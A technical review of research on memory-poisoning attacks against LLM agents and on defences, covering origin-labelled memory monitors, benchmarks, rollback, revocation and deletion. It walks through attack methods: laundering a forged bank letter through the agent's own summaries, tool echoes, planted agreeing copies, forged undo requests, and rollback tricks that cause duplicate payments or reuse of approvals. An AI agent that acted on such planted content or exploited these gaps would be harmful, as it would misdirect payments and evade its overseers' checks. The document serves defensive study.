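Computer security has had rules for handling untrusted data since the 1970s. Yedidel Louck's *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* builds on two of them. Under Biba's integrity principle, low-trust input can't raise the trust of an item it feeds into. Denning's lattice orders levels of trust and governs how data may move between them. Information-flow control software applies such rules as it runs by labeling each piece of data. When trusted and untrusted data combine, it labels the result untrusted.

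A system that spreads distrust from one piece of data to another and never removes it soon becomes unusable, so some labels have to change. Louck takes two conditions for changing them from later work on "nonmalleable" information flow. Robust declassification means that an attacker who influences only untrusted data can't cause the system to relax a restriction. Transparent endorsement means that only a party the system already trusts on the matter, and never the data itself, can raise the data's trust level.

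CaMeL and FIDES apply information-flow control to agents within a single session. Both keep untrusted data out of the context of the model that plans the agent's actions (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026). FIDES does this by holding the output of outside tools in variables (*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, 2026). When a model answers a question about a variable, the answer gets the combined label of the context and every variable used, according to the original FIDES paper, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). CaMeL checks each tool call against the origin of its data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that this doesn't require access to the model's internals.

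On day 9, either system could have refused a payment to an account number that came from the letter. But Louck points out that both assume the long-term memory is clean. If the harness saves the note without its label, nothing on day 30 marks account B as untrusted.

### Authority fixed at the time of writing

Louck designed TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), published in June 2026, to keep the label on the stored entry. A monitor, which is ordinary code between the agent and its memory, records each entry's origin when the agent writes it. The monitor takes the origin from the channel on which the content arrived and ignores anything the content claims about itself. The origin determines the entry's authority:

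| Origin | What the entry may justify |
|---|---|
| The user or a trusted tool | Actions and answers |
| The agent itself | Answers |
| An untrusted outside source | No action, though it can appear in an answer along with its source |

Anything derived from untrusted content inherits the untrusted label. The day 9 note therefore has the letter's authority, even though the agent wrote it. Unlike MemLineage, TMA-NM has no weights or thresholds that could weaken the label over several summaries. However, the monitor must be able to trace the note to the letter. The safe assumption is that everything in the context contributed to the note, which brings back the problem of coarse attribution, where harmless notes also become untrusted.

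An untrusted value can still justify an action if at least two independent trusted principals confirm it or if the user approves the exact action. The approval is a single-use token that covers the tool, the value, the amount, a random number and the time. If the user approves a payment of 4,000 euros to account B and the request then changes to account C, the approval is void.

The monitor also appends every write, every rise in authority and every verdict to a hash chain.

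### The decision on day 30

When the model requests the payment, the monitor follows a fixed procedure:

1. Read the value that matters for security, here account B.
2. Collect the retrieved untrusted entries that support this value. If there are none, allow the payment.
3. Count the independent trusted principals that confirm the value. If there are at least two, allow the payment.
4. Look for a fresh user approval of this exact action. If there is one, use it up and allow the payment.
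5. Otherwise, refuse.

The day 9 note supports account B and has an untrusted label, so the monitor goes on to step 3. The only trusted statement in memory names account A, and the user hasn't approved anything, so the monitor refuses the payment and the harness asks the user to confirm it. Other circumstances would lead to other verdicts:

| Circumstances | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The letter and two more untrusted documents name B | Refuse and ask the user |
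| The firm's supplier register also confirms B | Refuse and ask the user |
| The register and the bank's own records both confirm B | Allow |
| The user approves this payment to B | Allow once |
| The model requests a payment to A | Allow |

The last row applies even if the letter is genuine and the supplier has closed account A. The procedure checks for untrusted support but never requires trusted support, so it would also allow a payment to an account number the model had garbled or invented. This is consistent with Louck's guarantee, which covers only untrusted outside content.

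### Tool echoes and manufactured agreement

The previous section covered laundering through the agent's own summaries. Louck adds two other channels.

In a tool echo, a trusted tool returns the attacker's content. Suppose the agent sends the letter to the firm's document-reading service, which returns a table of the supplier's bank details. The service worked correctly, but a harness that trusts its output will treat account B as trusted. TMA-NM prevents this by giving a tool's output the least trusted label among the call's inputs. It trusts an output only if the tool is on an approved list and all the inputs were trusted.

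This rule can't account for what happened inside the tool earlier. Suppose a clerk believes the letter and types account B into the supplier register. On day 30, the agent looks up the supplier by name, and the register returns account B. Louck's rule treats that output as trusted because the name is a trusted input. If the harness doesn't also retrieve the day 9 note, the monitor finds no untrusted support for B and allows the payment.

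In manufactured agreement, the attacker plants several entries that make the same claim, for instance a letter, an email and a page on an imitation of the supplier's website. A defence that counts agreeing entries may accept the claim, but TMA-NM counts only trusted principals. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested A-MemGuard, which looks for consensus among memories, against attacks that repeated their claim in different words. On GPT-4o-mini, the attacks succeeded in 36.0% of cases with three copies and 68.1% with five. Without a defence, the rates were 45.1% and 76.5%. A-MemGuard reduced success by about the same amount each time, so much of the increase probably came from the extra copies' effect on the model.

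### Three theorems and a small model

Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise an entry's authority by transforming the entry. Let D(x) be the label that the defence gives entry x, with labels ordered untrusted < agent < trusted. The defence is malleable if, for some entry x and some laundering transformation τ,

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

Three theorems follow, each about a small formal model of an agent's memory:

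- **Insufficiency.** A gate is malleable if it decides from an entry's content, or from a lineage link that depends on the content, and an attack can get past it.
- **Necessity.** If the monitor doesn't fix the origin at the time of writing, an attack can succeed.
- **Sufficiency.** If the monitor does fix it, and authority rises only through two independent trusted principals or a fresh user approval, no untrusted entry can justify an action by itself.

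Louck wrote the model in TLA+, a language that describes a system as states and steps. Its checker, TLC, explores every state the system can reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two principals. For the insufficiency theorem, TLC found a working attack in which untrusted text is stored, paraphrased and then acted on. For the sufficiency theorem, it examined all 3,270 reachable states and found no violation.

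Three slots are far fewer than a real memory has, so Louck also used an inductive invariant, which is a condition that includes the security property and that no step can break. TLC started from every state in the small model that met the condition, including states the system could never reach, and confirmed that each possible step preserved it. Louck extends the result to any size by hand:

- Writing only fills an empty slot, so it can't change an entry that has already justified an action.
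- Paraphrasing changes the text and the lineage link, and the gate reads neither.
- Raising an entry's authority requires the two trusted principals.
- Acting requires exactly the condition that the security property states.

None of these steps depends on the number of slots or sessions. The argument is convincing, but no program has checked it, and Louck doesn't claim a fully mechanised proof. The result also depends heavily on its assumptions. In the last step, the gate is secure because it tests for the same property that the theorem states, using labels that are assumed correct in the model.

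The insufficiency theorem also assumes that laundering can erase a lineage link and that the gate then treats the entry as trusted. In a test with three models, Louck tried a stricter lineage gate that refused entries with an inconclusive history. This cut the success rate of self-summary attacks from 78% to zero. Tool echoes still succeeded in 74% of cases, and the gate blocked every legitimate action that relied on an entry with an inconclusive history.

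A more general limit on judging entries by their text comes from Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*. Suppose a gate sees text but has no other evidence of who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that it accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's imitation. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

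P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of what the gate reads in the two cases. The total variation distance, TV, measures how well anyone could tell them apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the distance between genuine and forged supplier letters is 0.1, a gate that accepts 95% of the genuine letters must accept at least 85% of the forgeries. If the forgeries imitate genuine letters perfectly, the distance is 0 and the gate must accept both at the same rate.

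TMA-NM also treats them alike because both come from an untrusted source, and it does not act on either until there is evidence from outside the letter.

### The eight-model benchmark

Louck tested TMA-NM on scenarios from 12 fields, including finance, payroll and healthcare, in which the agent could make payments, change settings or send data. The tests used eight models from six companies, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Louck ran every kind of attack 24 times against each model with each defence.

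| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Single-session information-flow control | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

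TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts through each channel, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. It also allowed every legitimate action that two trusted sources had confirmed, so it didn't stop the attempts by refusing everything. Unconfirmed legitimate actions, such as a payment based on a genuine letter, had to wait for the user.

The comparison with other defences is weaker evidence because Louck wrote simplified versions of them instead of running CaMeL or FIDES. The single-session version treats everything in memory as clean, so it allows whatever the undefended agent tries and has the same rates by design. Fei and colleagues ran CaMeL itself after compaction had turned the earlier conversation into a summary, and the attack succeeded in 3 of 36 banking cases. A summary within a session isn't long-term memory, but the result suggests that 68% isn't a good estimate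 for CaMeL.

The lineage version also depends on Louck's assumptions about what laundering erases. In its own scripted test, MemLineage blocked the agent's summary of untrusted text because the harness had recorded the link between the summary and that text.

Louck has a good answer to the objection that a better content filter would have worked. Three models scored each memory for malice, and Louck tried a range of thresholds for blocking. The threshold that stopped every laundering attack also blocked every legitimate action. Of the thresholds that allowed all the legitimate actions, the best one still let through 25.9% of the attacks. The sample was small, at 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions, but the result is what we would expect from Fei and colleagues' bound when the two kinds of text look alike.

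Louck also reproduced four attacks published by other researchers, including MemoryGraft. They succeeded in 38.2% of runs without a defence and in none of the 1,152 runs with TMA-NM. In a test on Mem0, the attack succeeded in 50% of 96 episodes against the undefended agent and in none against the protected agent. Mem0 rewrites the text it stores, but the monitor kept the labels in its own record, so the rewriting didn't affect them.

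### Removing the tamper-evident log

Louck then removed parts of TMA-NM one at a time. The figures below are averages over the eight models. In the third column of attacks, the attacker knew the defence and put false claims of confirmation in the planted text.

| Version | Plain attacks | Disguised attacks | Attacks with false confirmations | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44% | 28% | 22% | 96% |
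| Full TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Without origin binding | 44% | 28% | 22% | 96% |
| Without a way to raise authority | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Without the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

Removing origin binding returned attack success to the level of an undefended agent. Removing the two-principal rule blocked legitimate work. Removing the hash-chained log changed nothing, and Louck says the log is for auditing and doesn't enforce anything.

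This is the most direct evidence so far about what tamper evidence contributes against memory poisoning. In these attacks, the agent itself stored the false content, so the log was accurate, and the monitor didn't consult the log before deciding.

However, the test couldn't have shown the log's main benefit, because Louck assumes that the attacker can't change a label, and no attack in the benchmark tried to. If the labels were in an ordinary file, a script like Cisco's could change the note's origin to "user", and the monitor would allow the payment unless a check against an outside checkpoint exposed the change first.

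Xu and colleagues measured how often attacks succeed when labels are false. Like TMA-NM, their defence, PPMF, doesn't let a summary have more authority than its least trusted source. With correct labels, it blocked every unauthorised high-risk action they tested. When they forged 10% of the user confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they lowered 10% of the risk labels, 11.2% did. Missing labels were safer than false ones, because PPMF treats them as untrusted. With 20% of the source labels missing, no attacks succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went ahead fell to 81.4%. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping these labels in append-only logs.

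Tamper evidence can also stop an attack directly if the gate checks the record before it decides. Fei and colleagues studied Progent, which derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request. In all 1,108 automatic compactions the team recorded, Claude Code and Codex inserted the model's summary as a user message, which is where Progent looks for the request.

One of their experiments closely resembles the supplier's case. The user gives the landlord's account number, the agent reads a forged notice with a different number, and after compaction the user asks the agent to pay the rent. When Progent derived permissions from the compaction summary, they allowed payment to the forger's account in 91% of cases with one model and 59% with another. When it derived them from the user's own words, they never allowed that payment.

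Fei and colleagues therefore put an authentication tag on each user message when it arrives. At compaction, trusted code also commits to the complete list of messages in order. The gate checks this list and passes on either the user's exact words or nothing. In 76 test conversations, a version with tags alone accepted an old message that the attacker had replayed, because its tag was still valid. A version that didn't check for completeness accepted a list missing a later message, which could be the user's cancellation. The full gate accepted no replayed or incomplete list in 608 trials.

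Origin labels alone can't provide this protection. A cancelled instruction did come from the user, and only a complete record shows that the user withdrew it.

### When trusted sources are wrong

TMA-NM identifies the channel that text came through, which may not show who wrote it. If the monitor labels everything in the user's input box as the user's, text from a "Summarize with AI" button gets the user's authority, and so does the forged letter if someone pastes it into the chat.

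The monitor must also work out which entries support a value. Louck's main benchmark set the labels directly, but the ablation tests relied on matching text to find those entries. Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade this by disguising the value. An agent might also assemble an account number from fragments in several entries, none of which contains the whole number.

Requiring two corroborating sources doesn't help if an attacker controls both. In tests with three models, attacks that compromised one trusted source never worked. With two independent sources compromised, 67% of attacks succeeded, and requiring three sources reduced this to zero. When the two compromised sources belonged to the same administrative domain, 67% of attacks also succeeded if the monitor counted them separately, but none did if it counted them as one.

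A shared source of information can be harder to notice than a shared domain. The firm's supplier register and its accounting package may come from different companies, but if a clerk updated both from the letter, their agreement is no evidence that the letter is correct. A small firm may not have two independent sources for most suppliers, so the user would have to confirm each change.

Memory can also misstate permissions without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tested seven models that maintained records of who could authorise what in simulated organisations. In one case, a manager allowed an employee to buy lunches and coffee from a supplier, then narrowed the permission to lunches. A purchasing record later listed the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model added refreshments to the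 recorded permission, and the agent ordered them. When a stored record wrongly permitted an action, the agent took it 99% of the time.

One filter kept a permission only if every source it cited could grant it. This reduced unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also reduced legitimate actions from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because it removed valid permissions that also cited a colleague who couldn't grant them. Some errors remained because a record can cite the right manager and still state the wrong limits or expiry date.

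### Safe actions and biased answers

TMA-NM doesn't stop untrusted memories from influencing what the agent tells the user, and Louck reports that biased answers remained common under every defence. On day 30, the monitor would block a payment to account B, but if the user asked which account the supplier uses, the agent could still wrongly answer "B".

The false belief can still lead to the payment. The user might read the answer and make the transfer by hand. Or the harness might ask the user to approve account B, and the user might ask the agent whether the number is right. An agent that relies on the day 9 note would say yes, and the user's approval would be genuine. Showing the source with the answer helps only if the user notices that the source is the letter.

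Li and colleagues ran Louck's monitor on MPBench, a separate benchmark in which most later requests test the agent's answers. The benchmark's attack success rate therefore includes attacks on those answers, which TMA-NM doesn't promise to prevent. Recall is the share of cases in which the agent remembered what the user explicitly asked it to keep.

| Defence | Attack success, GPT-5.6-terra | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Recall, GPT-5.6-terra | Recall, GPT-4o-mini |
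|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 49.8% | 75.9% | 79.5% |
| MemLineage | 24.6% | 45.4% | 72.3% | 81.1% |
| TMA-NM, strict | 2.7% | 2.4% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6% | 6.2% | 86.3% | 85.9% |

The strict version withholds every entry derived from outside content. This protects answers, but the agent also lost most of what users had asked it to remember, because that information had arrived alongside outside content. A looser version, closer to Louck's procedure, restricted only values that matter for security, and attacks on GPT-4o-mini still succeeded 39.4% of the time. These results don't contradict Louck's figures for actions, but a firm that extended the same rule to answers could lose much of its agent's memory.

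SAFE-Mem, the defence that Li and colleagues propose, decides separately for each use of a claim. It orders claims by how much they can affect the agent's conduct:

description < attribute < preference < rule < permission

A description only reports what a source stated, while an attribute is a fact the agent may rely on in answers. Each claim c has a kind κ(c) and an authority α(c), which is the strongest kind its source can establish. It takes effect at the lower of the two:

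λ(c) = min(κ(c), α(c))

The harness shows the model a claim only if the claim's authority level is high enough for the request. Suppose a letter says "Supplier's account is now B". That claim is an attribute, but a letter can establish only a description. If the user asks what the letter said, the agent can report account B. If the user asks which account the supplier uses, the harness withholds the claim. A separate check refuses a payment if the account number isn't in the user's request and appears only in entries whose level is too low.

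These decisions depend on a model that classifies each request. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on whether a request asked for a description 85.3% of the time, and GPT-5.6-terra agreed 94% of the time. A mistake could let the letter's claim into an ordinary answer. SAFE-Mem also accepts what the user asks it to keep. If the user had read the letter on day 9, believed it and told the agent to remember account B, the claim would have had the user's authority.

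## Repairing memory after a poisoning is found

A false memory with the user's authority can pass all of these checks, and the firm may learn of it only on day 34, when the supplier says the invoice is unpaid. Louck's log blocked no attacks, but old entries are most useful at this point. If the memory had overwritten account A on day 9, the firm would have nothing to restore.

The firm now has to find the first bad entry, find what the agent derived from it, restore a good memory, and deal with the money already gone. No memory system can do the last of these by itself, and few are designed to do the others. Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works they coded. None of the 435 reported how well recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

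### Finding the first bad entry

The supplier's case is fairly easy because the wrong payment contains an account number. The firm can search the log for the first entry that names B, the day 9 note, and trace that note's lineage back to the letter.

Other attacks leave less to search for. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company whose agents put customer numbers in board reports because someone uploaded a document that looks like a compliance policy. The company assumes the model is at fault and retrains it, but the problem returns because the document is still in the memory store. An existing attribution method identified the model as the cause in all 64 test cases with confirmed harm. The paper's counterfactual test identified the responsible entry with 87.5% accuracy and no false alarms.

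A useful way to check a suspect entry is to remove it and repeat the request. In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting the planted entry from the store made more than 90% of the poisoned answers clean at three levels of difficulty, but the experimenters already knew which entry to delete.

### Finding what descends from it

Suppose that the agent wrote these five entries after reading the letter:

| Entry | Day | Text | Made from |
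|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | Supplier's account is now B | The letter |
| D₁ | 14 | Supplier: account B, 2% discount for early payment | P and the supplier's price list |
| D₂ | 20 | To pay on day 30: supplier at account B, printer 150 euros | D₁ and the printer's bill |
| C₁ | 22 | Deliveries now go to the new warehouse | The user |
| C₂ | 25 | Paid the courier 300 euros | The payment service |

P is the poisoned root. To find its descendants, the harness starts with a set containing only P and goes through the log in order, adding every entry that has a parent in the set. It adds D₁ because P is a parent of D₁, then D₂ because D₁ is a parent of D₂. It doesn't add C₁ or C₂, which have no parents in the set. One pass is enough because an entry's parents always come before it in the log.

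A repair can miss descendants of the poisoned memory if the recorded lineage is incomplete. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* therefore recommends that anyone who claims that a system has recovered also list which descendants they repaired and tested, and which they could not reach.

### Three ways to restore a good state

The firm can roll the whole memory back to a snapshot, a saved copy of its contents. A checkpoint can confirm that a snapshot is genuine but can't replace one. The firm can instead revoke P and its descendants, so that the harness no longer uses them. After revoking them, it can also replay the clean work by repeating the steps that wrote D₁ and D₂ but leaving P out of the input.

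D₁ and D₂ each contain a true fact that the memory has nowhere else, the discount and the printer's bill. With a snapshot from day 8, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Entries still naming B | Clean entries lost | True facts lost with D₁ and D₂ | Writes to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to day 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Revoke P, D₁ and D₂ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Revoke them and replay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

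Deleting P alone would leave account B in two entries. Rolling back and then repeating all the later work would save as much as replay does, but it would take four writes instead of two. Replay also needs the original price list and bill, so the harness must have kept them.

In an append-only memory, the harness adds the revocation as a new entry and recomputes the current view without the revoked entries, so P no longer supersedes account A. If the harness only hid P, A would stay superseded and the agent would have no account, as in the Graphiti test.

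### ChronoMem

Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, added whole-memory rollback to Google's Agent Development Kit, an open-source framework for building agents. Each write appends an event to a log and saves a snapshot of the entire memory as a new version:

S(vⱼ) = snap(e₁, …, eₜ)

Here eₜ is the last event included in version vⱼ. The snapshots take up storage, but restoring one doesn't require replaying the log. After a rollback, the agent can read only the restored version.

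A user can ask for a rollback in plain language, such as a return to the time before a trip to Paris. ChronoMem keeps a short description of what changed in each version and searches these descriptions twice, once by wording and once by meaning. It combines the two rankings with the formula

score(v) = 1 / (k₀ + rank by wording) + 1 / (k₀ + rank by meaning)

where k₀ is a constant, commonly 60. Versions near the top of both lists score best. A stronger ranking model can then reorder the leading candidates, and ordinary code restores the one that comes first.

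Su and colleagues adapted two benchmarks, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench. The agent first took in a whole history. They then requested a rollback to an earlier point, without giving a date or version number, and asked questions as if nothing had happened since.

ChronoMem's first choice was the right version in 20.5% of LoCoMo cases and 33.4% of MemoryAgentBench cases, according to the results table, though the text gives 39.4% for MemoryAgentBench. Answers still improved on LoCoMo, where three small open models scored 31% to 39% after a rollback, compared with 19% to 29% when they searched the memory without restoring a version. Telling the model to ignore later events, without changing the memory, produced scores below 3%.

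The answers were probably better than the version choices because neighbouring versions contain mostly the same facts. That similarity wouldn't help much after a poisoning, because restoring a version even one too late would keep the day 9 note. The tests included no poisoned memories. A firm that has found the first bad entry can avoid the search by giving ChronoMem a version number, and ChronoMem will restore that version exactly.

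The larger problem for the firm is that a ChronoMem rollback removes every later version. C₁ and C₂ would disappear from the agent's memory along with the forgery, and a mistaken rollback would be hard to reverse.

### Selective revocation and replay

Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* tests the method that lost nothing in the small example. The paper is undated and self-published on a personal website, apparently without peer review, so its results need caution even though it explains their limits clearly.

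Uyar argues that the repaired memory will be independent of the poisoned roots if four assumptions hold:

1. Everything that carries over between sessions does so through stored entries.
2. The lineage of those entries is complete.
3. The list of suspected roots includes every real one.
4. Repeating a write with the same clean inputs gives the same result.

Revocation cuts every path in the graph from the roots to the current memory, and replay uses only inputs that are clean or already rebuilt. If the system can't clean the inputs to a write, it rolls back to the snapshot and repeats everything that came after it.

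The main test combined eight task chains with two kinds of memory and two kinds of attack, giving 32 poisoned histories. Uyar ran six methods on each, 192 runs in total. A program with fixed rules stood in for the model. The results below are for the explicit attacks, because the stealthier ones rarely persisted even without a repair.

| Method | Attack still works | Later questions answered correctly | Model calls, retrieval memory | Model calls, summary memory |
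|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | Yes | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Full reset | No | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Revoke only | No | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Rollback and repeat | No | 75% | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | No | 75% | 9 | 17 |

Revoking alone retained nothing useful, presumably because the facts in the later questions came from entries with a poisoned ancestor, like the discount in D₁. Selective replay retained as much as rollback, with 9 extra model calls after detection instead of 17. Doing nothing also took 8 calls, which suggests that the repair took one call with selective replay and nine with rollback. With rolling summaries, selective replay saved no calls, because each summary mixes many sources and the system always fell back on rollback.

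Uyar then ran two of the eight chains on qwen2.5:14b, an open model run locally, three times each. The attack worked in all six runs without recovery and in none of the six with selective replay, which also kept the facts needed later. In one chain, a planted file had told the agent to consult a restricted document about reimbursements. After the system revoked four entries and repeated two writes, the agent went back to using the public policy and still remembered a contractor's meal allowance of $45 a day.

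These runs support the claim that replay can work with a real model. They don't test the saving over rollback, because Uyar ran no live rollback for comparison. Uyar also gave the system the poisoned root, usually a single file, so it didn't have to find the root itself, which is the hardest part of an investigation.

### Repair without complete lineage

Most agents have no such lineage record, and some will have to clean up their own memory. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemSecBench*, with 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. They gave a poisoned agent a neutral prompt that didn't identify the bad memory. On average, agents removed the false content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but removed it while keeping all the required true memories in only 56.1%. With GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, the second figure was 93.3% in one harness and 24.0% in another,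 so the harness evidently matters a great deal.

A record of each entry's source helps even without a full graph. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, planted 30 false entries in a store and compared seven ways to clean it. Each method's score, from 0 to 1, reflected how well it removed the poison, kept useful entries and prevented the poison from returning. Purging everything from untrusted sources did best, at 0.64, while OWASP's content detectors scored 0.036. Munirathinam wrote both the tool and the benchmark, but the gap is large.

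If an instruction is embedded in a true memory, no automatic method could remove it without destroying that memory. Munirathinam's tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes weakening suspect memories instead of deleting them. It also identifies this mixing of true and false content as a central difficulty.

### Actions a rollback can't undo

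Restoring the memory doesn't return the 4,000 euros. The firm has to contact its bank, and it still owes the supplier.

A rollback can also cause new harm, because it returns the agent to an earlier state without reversing what has happened in the outside world. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this mismatch to make an agent pay twice. If the firm restores its snapshot from day 8, C₂ disappears, and the agent may pay the courier's bill again.

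Banks and payment services often guard against duplicate payments by checking a reference number. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent ten times to a point just before a transfer. The model generated a new reference each time, and the simulated bank accepted all ten duplicates. Ten runs without a restore produced no duplicates. A dishonest payee who controls a service the agent uses could therefore crash the agent after each payment, prompting the framework to restore the agent, which would then pay again.

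Rewinding an agent's memory can also restore approvals that have already been used. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who obtains a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data, uses it, and then rewinds the agent to the moment before it was used. The agent still has the approval but no record of using it, so the employee can have it delete another customer's data. Reusing the approval worked in both attempts when the server checked only its signature, but failed in every attempt when the server kept its own list of used approvals.

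Payment records and used approvals should therefore be stored where a rollback can't change them. Revocation needs a similar exception. The entry "Paid 4,000 euros to account B" derives from the forged letter, but it is true, and the firm needs it to trace the money. The harness should keep the payment visible but stop using the entry as evidence of where the supplier banks.

Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible action and having a model compare new requests with the log after a restore. They haven't implemented this, and they note that an attacker might fool the model.

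### What defeats a repair

If the harness failed to record P as a parent of D₁, the search for descendants stops at P, and account B remains in two entries. If the harness records too many parents, as coarse attribution does, revocation can lose almost as much as rollback.

Both methods take more work when the poisoning is discovered late, because the agent keeps deriving entries from the false one. The last clean snapshot may also be gone. Wu and colleagues report that Hermes, a general-purpose agent, keeps at most 20 workspace snapshots per project by default, and a busy agent could exceed that limit long before day 34.

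Lin and colleagues point out that active summaries, plans and cached working state may still contain a claim after the harness removes the stored record. If a session is open during the repair, the agent could write account B back into memory from its context, so the firm should close open sessions first. It also has to check files and business records that the agent changed, because Uyar's proof covers only entries whose lineage the system tracks.

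### False alarms and forged undo requests

Repair tools give an attacker a new target. The attacker could write that the firm's earlier message about account A was fraudulent and ask the agent to undo it. If the agent complied, it would discard the true account and everything derived from it. ChronoMem seems especially exposed because it takes requests in plain language, though nobody appears to have tested such an attack.

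Automatic repair could do similar damage even without a forger. In a test by Ahad and colleagues, A-MemGuard rejected 80% of legitimate compliance documents and missed half of the attacks. A harness that revoked everything this detector flagged would lose most of its legitimate policies and keep many of the false ones.

An undo request should require at least as much authority as the entries it would remove, and a person should see the full list of those entries before approving it. *memory-blackbox*, by lavkumarv, is an open-source tool that traces an action to its sources, lists what a bad source could have influenced, and previews a rollback before applying it. It is at an early stage and includes a demonstration but no test against attackers. It rolls back by adding records and deletes nothing, so the true entries are still in the log if an undo request is later found to be forged.

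## Deleting data from a record built never to lose any

A memory that never loses an entry protects the firm against a forged undo request, but it also keeps entries the firm may have to delete. Suppose the supplier's driver sends her mobile number on day 16 so that the agent can arrange a delivery. The agent saves the number, and that evening's summary repeats it. On day 40 she asks the firm to delete it. A court might also order the firm to remove a false statement about someone, or a security team might find a password in an old note. The team should also change the password, since somebody may have copied it. The forged letter is a harder case, because the firm wants to keep the model from reading it but the firm's bank may need to see it.

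Ding and colleagues are right that "Immutability and deletion are in direct conflict" when a log's entries contain the text itself. Their example is Wright's ledger, whose rules block any revision. The conflict is much milder when a log commits to an entry without containing its text.

### What deletion can mean

A firm that says it deleted an entry may have done any of four things:

| Method | Can the agent retrieve the text? | Can someone with the disk read it? | Does the log still match old checkpoints? |
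|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the entry from retrieval | No | Yes | Yes |
| Add a tombstone, a record that the entry was withdrawn | No | Yes | Yes |
| Destroy the text and keep its hash | No | Only if a copy survives or the hash is guessable | Yes |
| Remove every trace | No | No | No |

If the firm removes every trace, the accountant's old root stops matching, and she can't tell the deletion from an attack. The firm would have to agree on a new starting point with everyone who holds a checkpoint.

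*MemLineage* uses tombstones and describes its deletion as "deliberately not destructive". The harness adds a leaf that names the withdrawn entry and the reason, and the original leaf stays in the log with a valid inclusion proof. An attacker therefore can't delete an inconvenient entry without leaving a signed record of the deletion. A tombstone alone isn't enough for the driver, because it doesn't destroy her number. But the original leaf is only a hash, so the firm could delete the text separately without breaking the log.

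LEDGER erases the value and keeps a tombstone, a marker that records only that someone deleted that slot. But it saves its tombstones in an ordinary file, so an intruder who can edit the file could erase a fact and add a tombstone to explain the gap.

Deleting an entry also changes the current view, and whether the entry it replaced should return depends on the reason for the deletion. When the firm withdraws the forged note about account B, account A should come back, but when the driver asks the firm to forget her number, the older number it replaced should stay out of the view. The tombstone therefore needs to record whether the harness should restore the earlier entry.

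### LEDGER's deletion procedure

Islam and colleagues delete a fact in four steps:

1. **Find the slots.** If the request identifies the messages that stated the fact, code looks up the slots that came from them. Otherwise, a model matches the user's description to known slots. Code also adds any slot that the description names outright, because the model sometimes finds none.
2. **Erase the values.** LEDGER erases every value recorded in those slots up to the request, including past, disputed and unconfirmed ones.
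3. **Scrub the conversation.** LEDGER+EP, which also keeps the raw conversation, removes the messages behind an erased value and any message that mentions one. It also removes earlier messages that name a deleted slot, and the agent's own earlier messages and tool calls about the same person or thing.
4. **Block the removed messages.** This stops LEDGER+EP from reading them in again after a crash.

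In the payments service example, the user says "forget the database" on day 12. LEDGER erases the stored values PostgreSQL 14 and PostgreSQL 16, along with the README file's disputed claim. When asked about the database on day 13, it declines to answer and gives the deletion as the reason, even if the question is about day 6. If the user later states a new value, LEDGER accepts it.

Islam and colleagues then tested requests that only described the fact, as a user's request normally would. They counted the questions for which a deleted value still reached the model or the user:

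| Memory | Reached the model | Reached the user |
|---|---|---|
| Full replay | 46 | 4 |
| Search over raw transcripts | 39 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 18 | 17 |
| LEDGER | 0 | 0 |
| LEDGER+EP | 0 | 0 |

The comparison favours LEDGER, because the two transcript systems could delete a message only by its identifier, so describing the message deleted nothing. Mem0 had the same limit in this set-up, and could remove a value only if its ordinary updates acted on the user's "forget" message. The transcript systems rarely repeated the value to the user, probably because the model's input also included the request to forget it. But they had still sent the value to the company that runs the model.

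LEDGER+EP still fails to delete one kind of message. Suppose the driver writes "you can reach me on" followed by her number, and the extraction model misses it. LEDGER then has no value to search for, and the message doesn't name the slot, so the message stays in the conversation store, where a later search can return it. Deletion also doesn't reach older snapshots, cached responses or the logs of earlier runs. Scrubbing can also remove too much. In the 540-day simulations, it removed 43 to 80 more messages per timeline than deletion from the plain transcript store did, and Islam and colleagues didn't measure how much useful detail was lost with them.

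### Keeping the text outside the log

A harness can combine LEDGER's erasure with MemLineage's signed history by storing the text separately and putting only a commitment in the log:

c = SHA-256(s ‖ m)

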